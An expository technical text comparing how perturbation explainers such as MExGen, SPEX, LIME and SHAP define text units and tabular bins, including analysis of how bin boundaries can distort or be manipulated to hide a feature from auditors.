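TokenSHAP was tested mainly by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether they scored lower than the real words. On average, the real words scored 0.033 higher with TokenSHAP, 0.019 higher when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 higher when scores were assigned at random. The expected difference for random scores is zero, so about half of TokenSHAP's advantage could be noise.

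### From coarse units to fine ones

A method can also start with large units and divide only those that matter. MExGen, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores whole sentences. For summaries, it then selects up to three sentences with high positive or negative scores, divides them into phrases and runs the explanation again, leaving the other sentences whole. For question answering, it divides only the top-scoring sentence, this time into words.

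MExGen finds phrases with a parser that arranges each sentence as a tree, with dependent words on branches below the words they modify. A branch of at most ten words becomes a phrase, and the software splits longer branches by the same rule. A second pass joins fragments that make little sense alone, such as "to" and "the store".

C-LIME, MExGen's version of LIME, hides at most three units at a time and makes ten copies per unit. For an article of 30 sentences, the first pass takes 300 model calls. If the second pass divides three of the sentences into five phrases each, there are 42 units, which take another 420 calls and bring the total to 720. Scoring 600 words directly at the same rate would take 6,000 calls.

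The saving depends on the first pass finding the right sentences. Like ShapBPT with image regions, MExGen never divides a sentence whose parts have effects that cancel out. Hiding only a few units at a time also makes it hard to detect the effect of a fact that the article states in five places, because at least two mentions always remain.

MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, when Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked text and measured the change in output. For one small model on news summaries, MExGen's C-LIME scored 14.7 and PartitionSHAP scored 10.7 (higher is better). For question answering, the scores were 61.2 and 59.4. PartitionSHAP forms its own clusters of tokens, so these results combine the effects of the units and the scoring method. C-LIME also beat another version of LIME that used the same units, which suggests that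 at least some of its advantage comes from the scoring.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe hierarchical methods for classifiers that predate MExGen. Some build phrases up from words, while HEDGE, from 2020, starts with the whole text and divides it, which is more practical for long texts. HEDGE chooses its divisions according to how the parts of the text interact, whereas MExGen's phrases depend only on grammar. But HEDGE scores a part by how far the predicted class leads the other classes, so it doesn't apply directly to generated text.

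### Searching for interactions

SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues introduce, keeps the small units and looks for the combinations that matter. It writes the model's output as a sum over all sets of units:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k \rangle} F(k)$$

Here $m$ is the presence vector, $k$ marks the units in a set, and $\langle m, k \rangle$ counts how many of those units are present. The coefficient $F(k)$ measures how much the output depends on whether that count is even or odd. For the set containing "never" and "fails", $F(k)$ is 1.25, a quarter of their interaction of 5.

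There are $2^n$ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large. It chooses the presence vectors so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups and it can calculate each group's sum. It then switches selected units in every vector and checks which sums change sign. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the pattern of sign changes identifies the units in its set. SPEX chooses the switches with an error-correcting code, so it can still identify the set when a few signs are misleading. It repeats this with three random groupings and uses the coefficients it has found to isolate others.

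Increasing the number of units from 100 to 1,000 raises the number of calls by only about half. But 100 units already require roughly 20,000 calls, which is impractical for many large models.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a set of units has a large coefficient, the sets made by leaving out one unit usually do too. In samples from two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. ProxySPEX therefore fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, since these trees are good at building combinations one unit at a time. It then extracts the coefficients from the trees. On two tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy.

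Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ calls in their experiments. That would be about 1,000 to 4,000 calls for 80 sentences and 44,000 to 175,000 for 2,000 tokens, so there is still reason to use larger units even with the method that needs fewer calls. With these numbers of calls, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs on new masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a Lasso surrogate did.

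In one example of what interactions can add, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

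Some combinations are hard to find this way. If an answer requires ten particular words, the formula needs 1,024 coefficients, all of size 1/1,024, so none stands out. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when there are many large coefficients. Neither paper settles which text unit is best, because both use words for some datasets and sentences for others.

### What happens when only the unit changes?

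Few experiments change the text unit while keeping the model and the texts fixed. Zafar and colleagues ran the most detailed of these. They trained four BERT-like models on each of three datasets, then used SHAP to score tokens, to score sentences by hiding them whole, and to score sentences by summing their token scores. The table shows the average percentage of the text they had to remove, in order of importance, before BERT's prediction changed (lower is better).

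| Units | Film reviews | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 | 25 | 38 |
| Whole sentences | 61 | 55 | 57 |
| Sentences, from summed token scores | 68 | 62 | 69 |

Tokens look far more faithful, but the test is biased towards them. Removing a sentence also removes its unimportant words, which count towards the percentage. Removing scattered tokens leaves broken text, which may itself change the prediction.

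The two sentence rows are easier to compare because both involve removing whole sentences. Hiding whole sentences did better than summing token scores for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Summing also adds up the sampling errors of many tokens, and even exact token scores need not add up to the score of those tokens treated as one unit. Averaging token scores, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does for methods that work on tokens, can produce another ranking because it removes the advantage of long sentences.

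Zafar and colleagues also argue that sentence explanations are more stable. When they repeated an explanation, the top quarter of units overlapped between runs by 12 to 67 percentage points more for sentences scored whole than for tokens. When they summed token scores to get sentence scores, the difference ranged from 17 points lower to 13 points higher. The stability therefore comes from estimating fewer scores. An average film review has ten sentences, which can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations, and the software made more than 2,000 calls, so there was little sampling noise.

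Another of their tests compared explanations of a trained model with those of a partly randomized copy, which should differ. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences in the two explanations had no overlap in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for tokens. But if two sentences are picked at random from ten, and then two more from the same ten, the pairs have no overlap 62% of the time, while large sets of tokens nearly always share some by chance. The sentence result is therefore weak evidence that the explanation reflects what the model learned.

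They also compared two trained models that made nearly the same predictions. Sentence explanations agreed more than token explanations on film reviews and medical abstracts, but less on Wikipedia articles for all four models. Those articles average 117 sentences, so the advantage of using sentences may depend on a text having few of them.

Results for newer language models are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removes parts of BoolQ prompts and measures how well the attributions agree between models. Agreement fell from 0.451 with sentences to 0.168 with words. This could mean that models use the same sentences but different words within them, or that the small effects of single words are harder to compare.

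The best unit depends partly on the method used to score it. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares words and sentences on 122 outputs from conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. Sentences worked better for two methods based on attention weights, which often concentrate on punctuation. Words worked better for a third method, AttnTrace, whose recall of the correct sources was 0.28 higher with words on one benchmark. But AttnTrace also needed far more model calls with words, so splitting the text into words was impractical for long conversations.

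Models' explanations of themselves have a related problem. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models rated both single tokens and whole attributes, and the two sets of ratings were often nearly uncorrelated. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) finds that requiring models to cite single sentences can make their citations worse without making their answers less correct. Neither study measures perturbation scores, but both give reason not to assume that a finer explanation contains the coarser one.

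User preferences don't settle the choice either. In the MExGen study, 56.2% preferred the explanation that mixed sentences and phrases and 43.8% preferred sentences alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zafar and colleagues asked people to label texts themselves, with either the top tokens or the top sentences highlighted:

| Highlighting | Correct labels, film reviews | Correct labels, Wikipedia articles |
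|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% |
| Tokens | 80% | 61% |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

They describe sentences as significantly better than tokens, but neither difference in accuracy was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. On film reviews, people did best with no highlighting. The task measured how well people recognised the correct label, not whether they understood what the model had used to make its prediction.

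Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of unit size, because smaller units also leave fewer model calls for each score, damage grammar differently when hidden, and let a removal test proceed in smaller steps. The best-supported advice is therefore about saving computation. For a long prompt, it makes sense to score sentences first, check the surrogate on deletions it wasn't fitted to, and divide a sentence further only if the question concerns its wording.

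## How do quantile bins turn numbers into units?

Most models for tabular data need a value in every column, so software can't delete the income from a loan application the way it can delete a word from a review. Entering 0 would describe an applicant who earns nothing rather than remove the income, and the model would respond to that value. Sokol and Flach point out that a table may not need an interpretable representation to be readable, since a column called "income" already means something to a person. It does need one if the explanation is meant to measure the effect of presence and absence, which requires defining what an absent income is.

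LIME cuts each numerical column into bins, and the unit for income becomes "income is in the same bin as that of the applicant being explained". An income in any other bin counts as absent. The replacement is therefore an ordinary income, which is less strange than a grey patch in a photograph. But LIME chooses each column's replacement separately, so it can still produce out-of-distribution inputs, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

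### From a column to a presence vector

LIME first computes three quartile boundaries for each numerical column of the training data. For each bin, it also records the share of rows and the mean and standard deviation of the values. The bins can hold unequal shares of the rows. If 80% of applicants have no savings, all three boundaries are 0, and LIME merges them. That leaves one bin for "0 or less" with 80% of the rows and one for "above 0" with 20%.

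To explain an applicant, LIME finds the bin that contains each of the applicant's values. It then creates 5,000 rows, the first of which is the unaltered applicant. For every other row, it draws a bin number in each column, with each bin's probability equal to its share of the training data. The presence vector gets a 1 where the drawn bin is the applicant's own and a 0 otherwise. LIME then draws a number from each drawn bin, using a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. The model receives these numbers, while the surrogate receives only the presence vectors.

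*lime tabular*, a copy of LIME's code for tables, shows that LIME draws a new number even when a unit is on. When the income unit is on, the sample therefore has an income from the same bin as the original, but not necessarily the same income.

Suppose the income boundaries are 24,000, 35,000 and 52,000, and the age boundaries are 31, 42 and 55. The applicant earns 41,000 and is 29 years old.

| Row | Income | Age | Bin numbers | Presence vector | Weight |
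|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 41,000 | 29 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Copy A | 37,200 | 24 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Copy B | 45,900 | 61 | 3, 4 | 1, 0 | 0.64 |
| Copy C | 19,500 | 27 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.64 |
| Copy D | 30,100 | 38 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.41 |
| Copy E | 88,000 | 47 | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 0.41 |

With LIME's default bandwidth, a sample with $s$ of $d$ units off gets weight $\exp(-s/(1.125\,d))$, which never falls below 0.41, however many columns the table has.

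This makes the explanation much less local than it sounds. Each unit is on in only a quarter of the copies, compared with half for an image. With ten columns, a copy with every unit on appears about once in a million draws. The weights raise the effective share of copies with a given unit on only from 25% to about 27%. By default, LIME therefore compares the applicant's income bin with the other bins among applicants of nearly every kind, not only similar ones.

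### What a coefficient measures

LIME draws the columns independently, and its weight is a product with one factor per column. Apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty, the coefficient of column $j$ is therefore again a difference between two averages:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j \in B_j] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j \notin B_j]$$

Here $B_j$ is the bin that contains the applicant's value, and the other columns vary in both averages.

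Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analyse a simplified version of this procedure. They prove that for a linear model, the coefficient is the model's slope multiplied by a factor that depends on the bin. Their formula for the factor amounts to the average value inside the bin minus the average value outside it. Suppose incomes follow a normal distribution, all copies count equally, and the model's output rises by 1 for each standard deviation of income. The coefficient for income is then:

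| Applicant's income quartile | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −1.69 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 1.69 |

The model treats income the same way for everyone, yet the coefficient changes sign and varies by a factor of four. The value −0.43 means only that incomes outside the applicant's bin are higher on average, but a reader could easily think the model counts income against this applicant.

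### Other bins, or no bins

LIME's documentation lists three built-in binning methods (quartile, decile and entropy), and users can also define their own bins. Decile binning makes ten bins, each with a tenth of the data. Entropy binning fits a small decision tree to each column, using the training labels, and cuts the column where the tree splits. This gives at most eight bins and is class-aware, but it uses the labels rather than the model's predictions.

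The three options cut the petal lengths in the iris dataset, a standard collection of measurements of 150 flowers from three species, as follows:

| Option | Boundaries in cm | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Quartile | 1.60, 4.35, 5.10 | 4 |
| Decile | 1.40, 1.50, 1.70, 3.90, 4.35, 4.64, 5.00, 5.32, 5.80 | 10 |
| Entropy | 2.45, 4.45, 4.75, 5.15 | 5 |

One species has petals shorter than 2 cm, while the other two have petals of at least 3 cm. The entropy option puts a boundary in that gap. The quartile option splits the short-petalled species at 1.60 cm, because its boundaries depend only on the number of flowers on each side.

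Deciles describe the flower more precisely than quartiles, but each unit is then present in only about a tenth of the copies, and "absent" covers nine bins instead of three.

If a user switches binning off, LIME draws each numerical value from a normal distribution with the column's mean and standard deviation, and fits the surrogate to the standardised values. Numerical columns then have no "off" state. The coefficient is a slope, the change in the output when the value rises by one standard deviation, so it shows whether the output rises or falls with the value, which a binned coefficient can't.

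A slope can also miss an effect that rises and then falls. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to applicants in the middle two age quartiles and 0.2 to those in the youngest and oldest. If ages are spread symmetrically, the slope for an applicant of average age is 0, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. With quartile bins, the coefficient is 0.8 minus the average of the other three bins (0.2, 0.2 and 0.8), or 0.4. Binning is better when a middle range matters, and a slope is better when the model responds roughly in a straight line.

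Switching binning off also affects which rows LIME samples. By default, LIME then draws values around the column's mean, so few samples fall close to an applicant with an unusually high income. Another setting centres the draws on the applicant. Sokol and colleagues object that even then the spread comes from the whole dataset, and that LIME loses the locality it gained by comparing each sampled value with the applicant's own bin. They are right that without binning only the distance weights keep the explanation local, though with the default bandwidth the binned version isn't very local either.

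### What the coding throws away

The first loss is the difference between values in the same bin. Suppose a model approves every applicant who earns more than 40,000 and rejects everyone else. It approves our applicant, who earns 41,000, and rejects a second applicant of the same age who earns 36,000. Both incomes fall in the bin from 35,000 to 52,000, so the two applicants have the same bins, and LIME draws their copies from the same distributions.

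If 70% of the incomes that LIME draws from this bin exceed 40,000, the average output inside the bin is 0.7. The averages in the other three bins are 0, 0 and 1, or 0.33 overall. Income therefore gets a coefficient of about 0.37 in favour of approval for both applicants. That coefficient is badly misleading for the second applicant, whose income is the only reason for the rejection. The two explanations differ only because of sampling noise and the one unaltered row among the 5,000.

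The second loss happens when LIME replaces the bin numbers with ones and zeros. Copies D and E in the table above have the same presence vector, although one earns less than the applicant and the other earns more than twice as much. The next table shows the average output of three imaginary models in each income quartile, for an applicant in the third quartile.

| Model | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Coefficient |
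|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

Moving to the highest quartile would raise the average output by 0.2 under model A, but lower it by 0.1 under B and by 0.4 under C. The coefficient is the same for all three models, so an applicant can't use it to find out whether a higher income would help.

Better boundaries don't prevent this. Sokol and Flach give an example where the bins separate a model's two classes well, but the row being explained lies between a bin of one class and two bins of the other. The coding merges those three bins, so it no longer separates the classes.

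LIME could avoid the second loss by giving the surrogate a separate one-or-zero column for each bin, because it still has the bin numbers when it makes the presence vectors. Sokol and colleagues explain that dropping the bins that don't contain the explained value keeps the explanation short and focused on that value. With quartiles, keeping all the bins would require three coefficients per feature instead of one, which seems worthwhile if someone has asked what they should change.

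Categorical features with more than two values collapse in the same way. A random forest trained to recognise poisonous mushrooms gave one foul-smelling mushroom a 1.0 probability of being poisonous. LIME's coefficient for "odour = foul" was 0.26. Changing the odour to "none" lowered the probability to 0.70, while the seven other odours lowered it only to between 0.86 and 0.89. The coefficient mostly reflects the change to "none", because odourless mushrooms make up 59% of the training examples that don't smell foul. LIME would give the same forest a different coefficient if the training data contained a different mix of mushrooms.

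The first loss does not occur with a categorical feature. "Present" means exactly the same category, so the unit does not group different values together.

### Why the way back to numbers is random

With LIME's defaults, each presence vector gives exactly one perturbed copy of an image or a text. For a table, the vector (0, 1) could stand for an applicant who earns 19,500 or one who earns 88,000. Even a 1 does not determine the exact number, so the same model can give different outputs for identical presence vectors.

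Sokol and colleagues identify these draws as the source of an instability in LIME that earlier researchers had reported without finding its cause. With the default sample of 5,000 rows, the effect on a strong coefficient is small. In the example with the 40,000 threshold, the typical sampling error is about 0.015, against a coefficient of 0.37. Sampling error matters more for columns with weak effects, whose order can easily change between runs.

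Some of the error remains however many samples are drawn, because LIME's truncated draw uses the bin's mean and standard deviation as if the bell curve had not been cut. LIME's *Releases* page records this draw as a change from an earlier method. It works badly for a lopsided bin. Suppose the top income bin runs from 60,000 to 2 million, with a mean of 110,000 and a standard deviation of 150,000. Cutting off everything below 60,000 raises the average draw to about 200,000, so the "highest quartile" incomes given to the model would average nearly twice the real ones.

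Sokol and Flach fix this by reversing the order. The software samples complete rows of ordinary numbers, sends them to the model, and only then computes their bins and presence vectors. Because it keeps each row alongside its vector, it never has to turn a bin back into a number.

The drawback is that someone must choose a sampler for the original numbers that stays local and still produces varied rows, whereas drawing by bin automatically covers the applicant's own range and all the others. Sokol and colleagues add that the rows must receive clearly different predictions, or the surrogate has nothing to fit. They compared several samplers by generating 150 points around one iris flower, and found that some may not easily reach the nearest point where the model's prediction changes.

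A sampler can also draw values from too narrow a range for the bins. If it only produces incomes within 5,000 of the applicant's 41,000, every row falls in the applicant's bin, so the income unit is always on and the surrogate can't estimate its effect. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the same problem with a very small bandwidth, where the only rows with non-negligible weight have every unit on and the surrogate reduces to a constant.

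Their analysis also suggests that the order matters less than Sokol and Flach imply. When the training data follow a normal distribution and the sampler uses that same distribution, drawing numbers first and then binning them gives the same distribution of rows as drawing bins first. Explanations would then vary just as much from run to run. Reversing the order helps because it allows a better sampler. Both losses remain, because the software still codes the rows as ones and zeros before it fits the surrogate.

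## How far can bin boundaries change a tabular explanation?

LIME's coefficient for a binned numeric feature is the average output in the row's own bin minus the average output in the other bins, so moving the edges of the row's bin can change the coefficient. Suppose a feature takes every value from 0 to 100 equally often, and a model outputs 1 for values above 70 and 0 otherwise. The row being explained has the value 72, so the model outputs 1. LIME draws each bin equally often, and we assume for simplicity that it draws values evenly within a bin.

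| Number of equal bins | Bin containing 72 | Average output in that bin | Average output in the others | Coefficient | Surrogate R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 to 100 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 66.7 to 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 50 to 75 | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 60 to 80 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 70 to 80 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

The model and the row are the same in every line. With thirds, the value 72 gets a large positive weight. With quartiles, LIME's default, it gets a small negative weight, even though the model uses only this feature. The weight is negative because most of the bin from 50 to 75 lies below the threshold, while the whole top quartile lies above it. LIME's actual samples cluster towards the middle of each bin, which widens the gap slightly, to about −0.22 for quartiles and 0.95 for thirds.

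Using more bins doesn't reliably improve the explanation. Deciles do well here because one of their boundaries happens to fall on the threshold of 70. If the threshold were 75 and the row's value 77, quartiles would give a perfect 1.00, thirds 0.75 and deciles only 0.28.

Custom boundaries allow much larger changes. With the earlier threshold of 70 and only two bins, a boundary at 70 gives the value 72 a coefficient of +1. A boundary at 73 puts 72 in the lower bin, where the average output is 3/73, or 0.04, and the coefficient becomes −0.96. Moving the boundary by three units therefore shifts the coefficient across almost its whole possible range.

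Readers can detect the problem with the quartiles from R-squared, but not the problem with the boundary at 73. With that boundary, the surrogate separates nearly all high outputs from low ones, so its R-squared is 0.86, the same as for thirds. It is badly wrong only for values between 70 and 73. Misleading explanations are therefore most likely for people whose values are just past a threshold, who have a particularly good reason to ask for an explanation.

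### Bins that cancel a feature

A model doesn't need a sharp threshold for this to happen. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse LIME's default procedure with arbitrary bin boundaries. Their earlier result for linear models carries over. With many samples, a feature $j$ that the model multiplies by $\lambda_j$ gets approximately the coefficient

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \left( m_{\text{own}} - \frac{1}{p-1} \sum_{b \neq \text{own}} m_b \right)$$

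where $p$ is the number of bins and $m_b$ is the average value that LIME draws from bin $b$. The boundaries enter through these averages. If the average in the row's own bin equals the average of the others, the coefficient is zero, however large $\lambda_j$ is.

One experiment showed this with a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10, and a row with values near the middle. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins per feature, but all ten were close to zero with five. The results of 100 repeated runs agreed with the theory.

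With four bins, a feature value of 1 falls in the range from 0 to 5, which has an average of 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so the coefficient is $3.33\lambda_j$. With five bins, the value falls in the range from −2 to 2, which has an average of 0. The other four bins also average 0, so the coefficient is 0. A value of −1 also has a coefficient of 0 with five bins, but $-3.33\lambda_j$ with four.

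Garreau and von Luxburg regard the cancellation as a flaw because changing the bins shouldn't erase a feature that the model uses. They're right that a reader would misinterpret ten zeros, but the four-bin explanation isn't obviously better. For a linear model, KernelSHAP assigns each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which here is $\lambda_j$. Compared with that, the five-bin coefficient is too low by $\lambda_j$ and the four-bin coefficient is too high by $2.33\lambda_j$. The four-bin coefficient also changes sign as the feature's value crosses 0.

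In this default version, the bandwidth does not affect the explanation's coefficients when the model is linear. It does in the simplified version that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed earlier, which weighted each copy by its distance from the row in the original numbers rather than by how many bins matched. They explained the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, which is equally sensitive to both features. At a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

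Their formula shows when this happens. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the feature's mean and standard deviation, $\xi$ the row's value and $m$ the midpoint of its bin. The coefficient is zero when the bandwidth $\nu$ satisfies

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2 \, \frac{\xi - m}{m - \mu}$$

The weights shift the average sampled value from the mean $\mu$ towards the row's value $\xi$. At this bandwidth, the weighted average is exactly the bin's midpoint, so the values inside and outside the bin have the same average. This is possible only if the midpoint lies between $\mu$ and $\xi$, so whether a feature can vanish depends on the bin's edges.

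Bin boundaries can also make a feature seem equally important for distant rows. Suppose a model outputs 1 only for applicants in the top quartile of both income and age. An applicant in the top income quartile and the lowest age quartile gets an output of 0, and small changes to either number leave it at 0. With equal weights, income still gets a coefficient of 0.25, the same as for an applicant whose output is 1. Garreau and von Luxburg found this pattern in explanations of a regression tree. They suggest that a distance that also uses the original numbers could reduce the pattern, and they expect it to be less visible in tables with many columns.

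### How to manipulate the least-squares solution

Sokol and Flach work out what the surrogate can learn from binned data when there are two columns, say income and age. They sort the sampled rows into four groups. There are $w_{11}$ rows that share both the explained row's bins, $w_{10}$ that share only its income bin, $w_{01}$ that share only its age bin, and $w_{00}$ that share neither. With $N$ rows in total, equal weights and an intercept $\beta_0$, least squares gives the income coefficient $\beta_1$ and the age coefficient $\beta_2$ that satisfy

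$$\beta_0 + \frac{w_{11}+w_{10}}{N}\beta_1 + \frac{w_{11}+w_{01}}{N}\beta_2 = \bar{y}$$

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 + \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{10}}\beta_2 = \bar{y}_{\text{income}}$$

$$\beta_0 + \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{01}}\beta_1 + \beta_2 = \bar{y}_{\text{age}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the model's average output over all rows, $\bar{y}_{\text{income}}$ is its average over the rows that share the income bin, and $\bar{y}_{\text{age}}$ is its average over the rows that share the age bin. The surrogate has to reproduce these three averages, and its coefficients depend on nothing else about the model.

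The equations contain only the explained row's bins, because the presence vector does not distinguish between the other bins. Sokol and Flach conclude that more than three bins per column may bring no benefit, since the two boundaries around the explained value matter most. This is correct for a fixed set of rows, but when LIME generates the rows from the bins, the other boundaries can still affect which values it draws.

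The equations also show how someone could manipulate an explanation without changing the model. That person could move a boundary so that different rows fall inside the bin, or keep the boundaries and change how many rows each group contains. The second method can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose that sharing the applicant's income bin raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.9 among people in the applicant's age bin, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 among everyone else. If a quarter of the sampled people in each income bin are in that age bin, the income coefficient is 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.05. If three quarters are, the coefficient is 0.25.

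Sokol and Flach give an example in which good and bad bins can produce the same explanation. They divide 24 evenly spaced points in two ways, once by quantiles and once along the model's decision boundary. After they add six points to the second version, the ratios between the groups are the same in both. If the added points also make the average outputs match, a surrogate without an intercept has identical coefficients in the two versions.

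One of their remarks needs correcting. They argue that rows outside both of the explained row's bins can affect only the intercept, because the surrogate's prediction for such a row is just $\beta_0$. That would be true if the intercept could change on its own. But the surrogate's predictions for the other three groups include $\beta_0$ too, so when it changes, the coefficients have to change to compensate. With equally large groups, the equations give

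$$\beta_1 = \frac{y_{11} + y_{10} - y_{01} - y_{00}}{2}$$

where $y_{00}$ is the average output for rows that share neither bin, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose the four averages are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, in the order of the formula. The income coefficient is then 0.4. If someone instead samples the last group from a region where the model outputs 1, the coefficient falls to 0. Their own solution contains this effect, since the overall average $\bar{y}$ includes every row.

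The remark does hold for a surrogate without an intercept, where the same balanced design gives $\beta_1 = (y_{11} + 2y_{10} - y_{01})/3$. But LIME fits an intercept, and with two columns and quartile bins, 56% of its rows share neither bin with the applicant. Manipulation is therefore easier than Sokol and Flach suggest, because these rows, which seem least relevant to the applicant, can also change the coefficients.

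### Boundaries that follow the predictions

One response is class-aware binning, which puts boundaries where the model's predictions change. In the opening example, this would give a single boundary at 70, a coefficient of 1 and a surrogate that fits perfectly. Sokol and Flach recommend using decision trees to choose the boundaries, because fitting a tree involves searching for the cuts that best separate different outputs.

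They measure the quality of a division by how uniform the outputs are within each cell, which is the region defined by one bin from every column. For a classifier they use Gini impurity, $\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the share of the cell's rows in class $c$. The impurity is 0 for a cell with only one class and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. For numerical outputs they use the average squared distance from the cell's mean. They average either measure over the cells, giving larger cells more weight.

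They compared trees with quartile bins on four datasets, two for classification (wines and breast tumours) and two for regression (Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes). In the local versions, they built the bins or the tree only from rows near the one being explained. Trees reached the same uniformity with far fewer cells:

| Data | Cells that quartile bins used | Leaves a tree needed to do better |
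|---|---|---|
| House prices, all rows | 441 | 80 |
| House prices, nearby rows | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes, all rows | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes, nearby rows | 245 | 112 |

Sokol and Flach used the datasets' true labels in this experiment instead of a black-box model's predictions, and argue that the substitution doesn't affect the experiment's validity. It does limit what the experiment shows about explanations. An explanation needs to follow the model's predictions, which can change in different places from the labels, especially when the labels are noisy or the model is wrong.

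The test also favours trees, because they are trained to minimise the same kind of impurity that it measures, and Sokol and Flach scored each local tree on the rows they had used to build it. The diabetes comparison is especially hard to interpret, because a cell with one row is perfectly uniform wherever its boundaries are. That dataset has only 442 rows, so with 428 quartile cells almost every row is alone in its cell, and even the winning tree has about two rows per leaf.

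Uniform cells don't guarantee a good explanation. In the opening example, thirds have an average Gini impurity of 0.060, and the two bins divided at 73 have a slightly better 0.058. Yet for the value 72, the thirds give a coefficient of 0.90 and the two bins give −0.96. The experiment therefore supports the claim that trees describe labelled data compactly, but it doesn't compare the explanations that the two kinds of bins produce.

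A tree's leaves also differ from LIME's bins. A tree might split age at 30 for people with low incomes and at 55 for people with high incomes, whereas LIME needs one set of age bins for everyone. Copying the tree's boundaries into LIME would lose this flexibility, so the results support using the tree itself as the surrogate more than they support copying its boundaries.

Sokol and colleagues had earlier shown an example of this on two moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. They explained a random forest's prediction for one point with a linear surrogate and with a regression tree. The tree followed the forest's curved boundary better, and its branches provided the ranges for the explanation, so there was no separate binning step. They chose the point to illustrate the difference, so the example doesn't show how often a tree would help.

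In 2024, Sokol and Flach wrote that they knew of no class-aware binning in the literature on explanations. They overlooked LIME's entropy option, which uses the labels to set bin boundaries. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two R packages that also depart from shared quartiles. The localModel package makes separate bins for each row it explains, and iml uses no bins.

Choosing boundaries one column at a time can miss effects that depend on two columns. Suppose a model approves young applicants only if they earn less than 40,000 and older applicants only if they earn more. If half the applicants at every income level are young, the approval rate is 50% on both sides of 40,000, so cutting there would not improve a tree fitted to income alone. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) accounts for such interactions when it bins features for a classifier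 that people can read directly. A perturbation explanation could use the same idea with a black-box model's predictions in place of the labels.

### When the data are binned before SHAP sees them

For tables, KernelSHAP normally replaces an absent value with values from a set of background rows, so it needs no bins. In the opening example, if the background covers the whole range evenly, the value 72 gets a score of 0.7, which is the model's output of 1 minus the average output of 0.3. But if whoever prepared the data replaced exact ages with age groups, the scores depend on those groups.

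Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, show how much binning can change the explanation for one person. They used US census data from Virginia and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. With exact ages, age was this person's most important feature, with a score of 0.99. They then divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range. The model stayed the same, but the score for age fell to 0.37 and its rank fell from first to fifth.

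Their explanation is that a range can make an unusual value look ordinary. If most loan applicants are 40 or older, an age of 30 stands out against the background. When the range "under 50" replaces the exact age, the same applicant belongs to the largest group, and SHAP has little difference to attribute to age.

Hwang and colleagues also report that binning moved age by as many as 20 places in the ranking. In that experiment they trained a new model for every set of bins, so part of the change may come from the models. The dataset has only eight features, so the ranking must include the separate columns they created for each category of job, education and so on. Many of those columns probably have scores close to zero, so a small change in age's score could move it past a lot of them. When age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places, which is more informative than the largest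 move.

They then searched for boundaries that would hide age's influence. In their scenario, a company wants to use age in its decisions without an auditor noticing. The auditor can query the model and run SHAP, but receives only data that the company has processed. An optimisation program tried 300 sets of boundaries between the ages of 17 and 94 to find the one that pushed age furthest down the ranking. The boundaries it found usually hid age better than equal-width ranges did, but the advantage shrank as the number of ranges grew.

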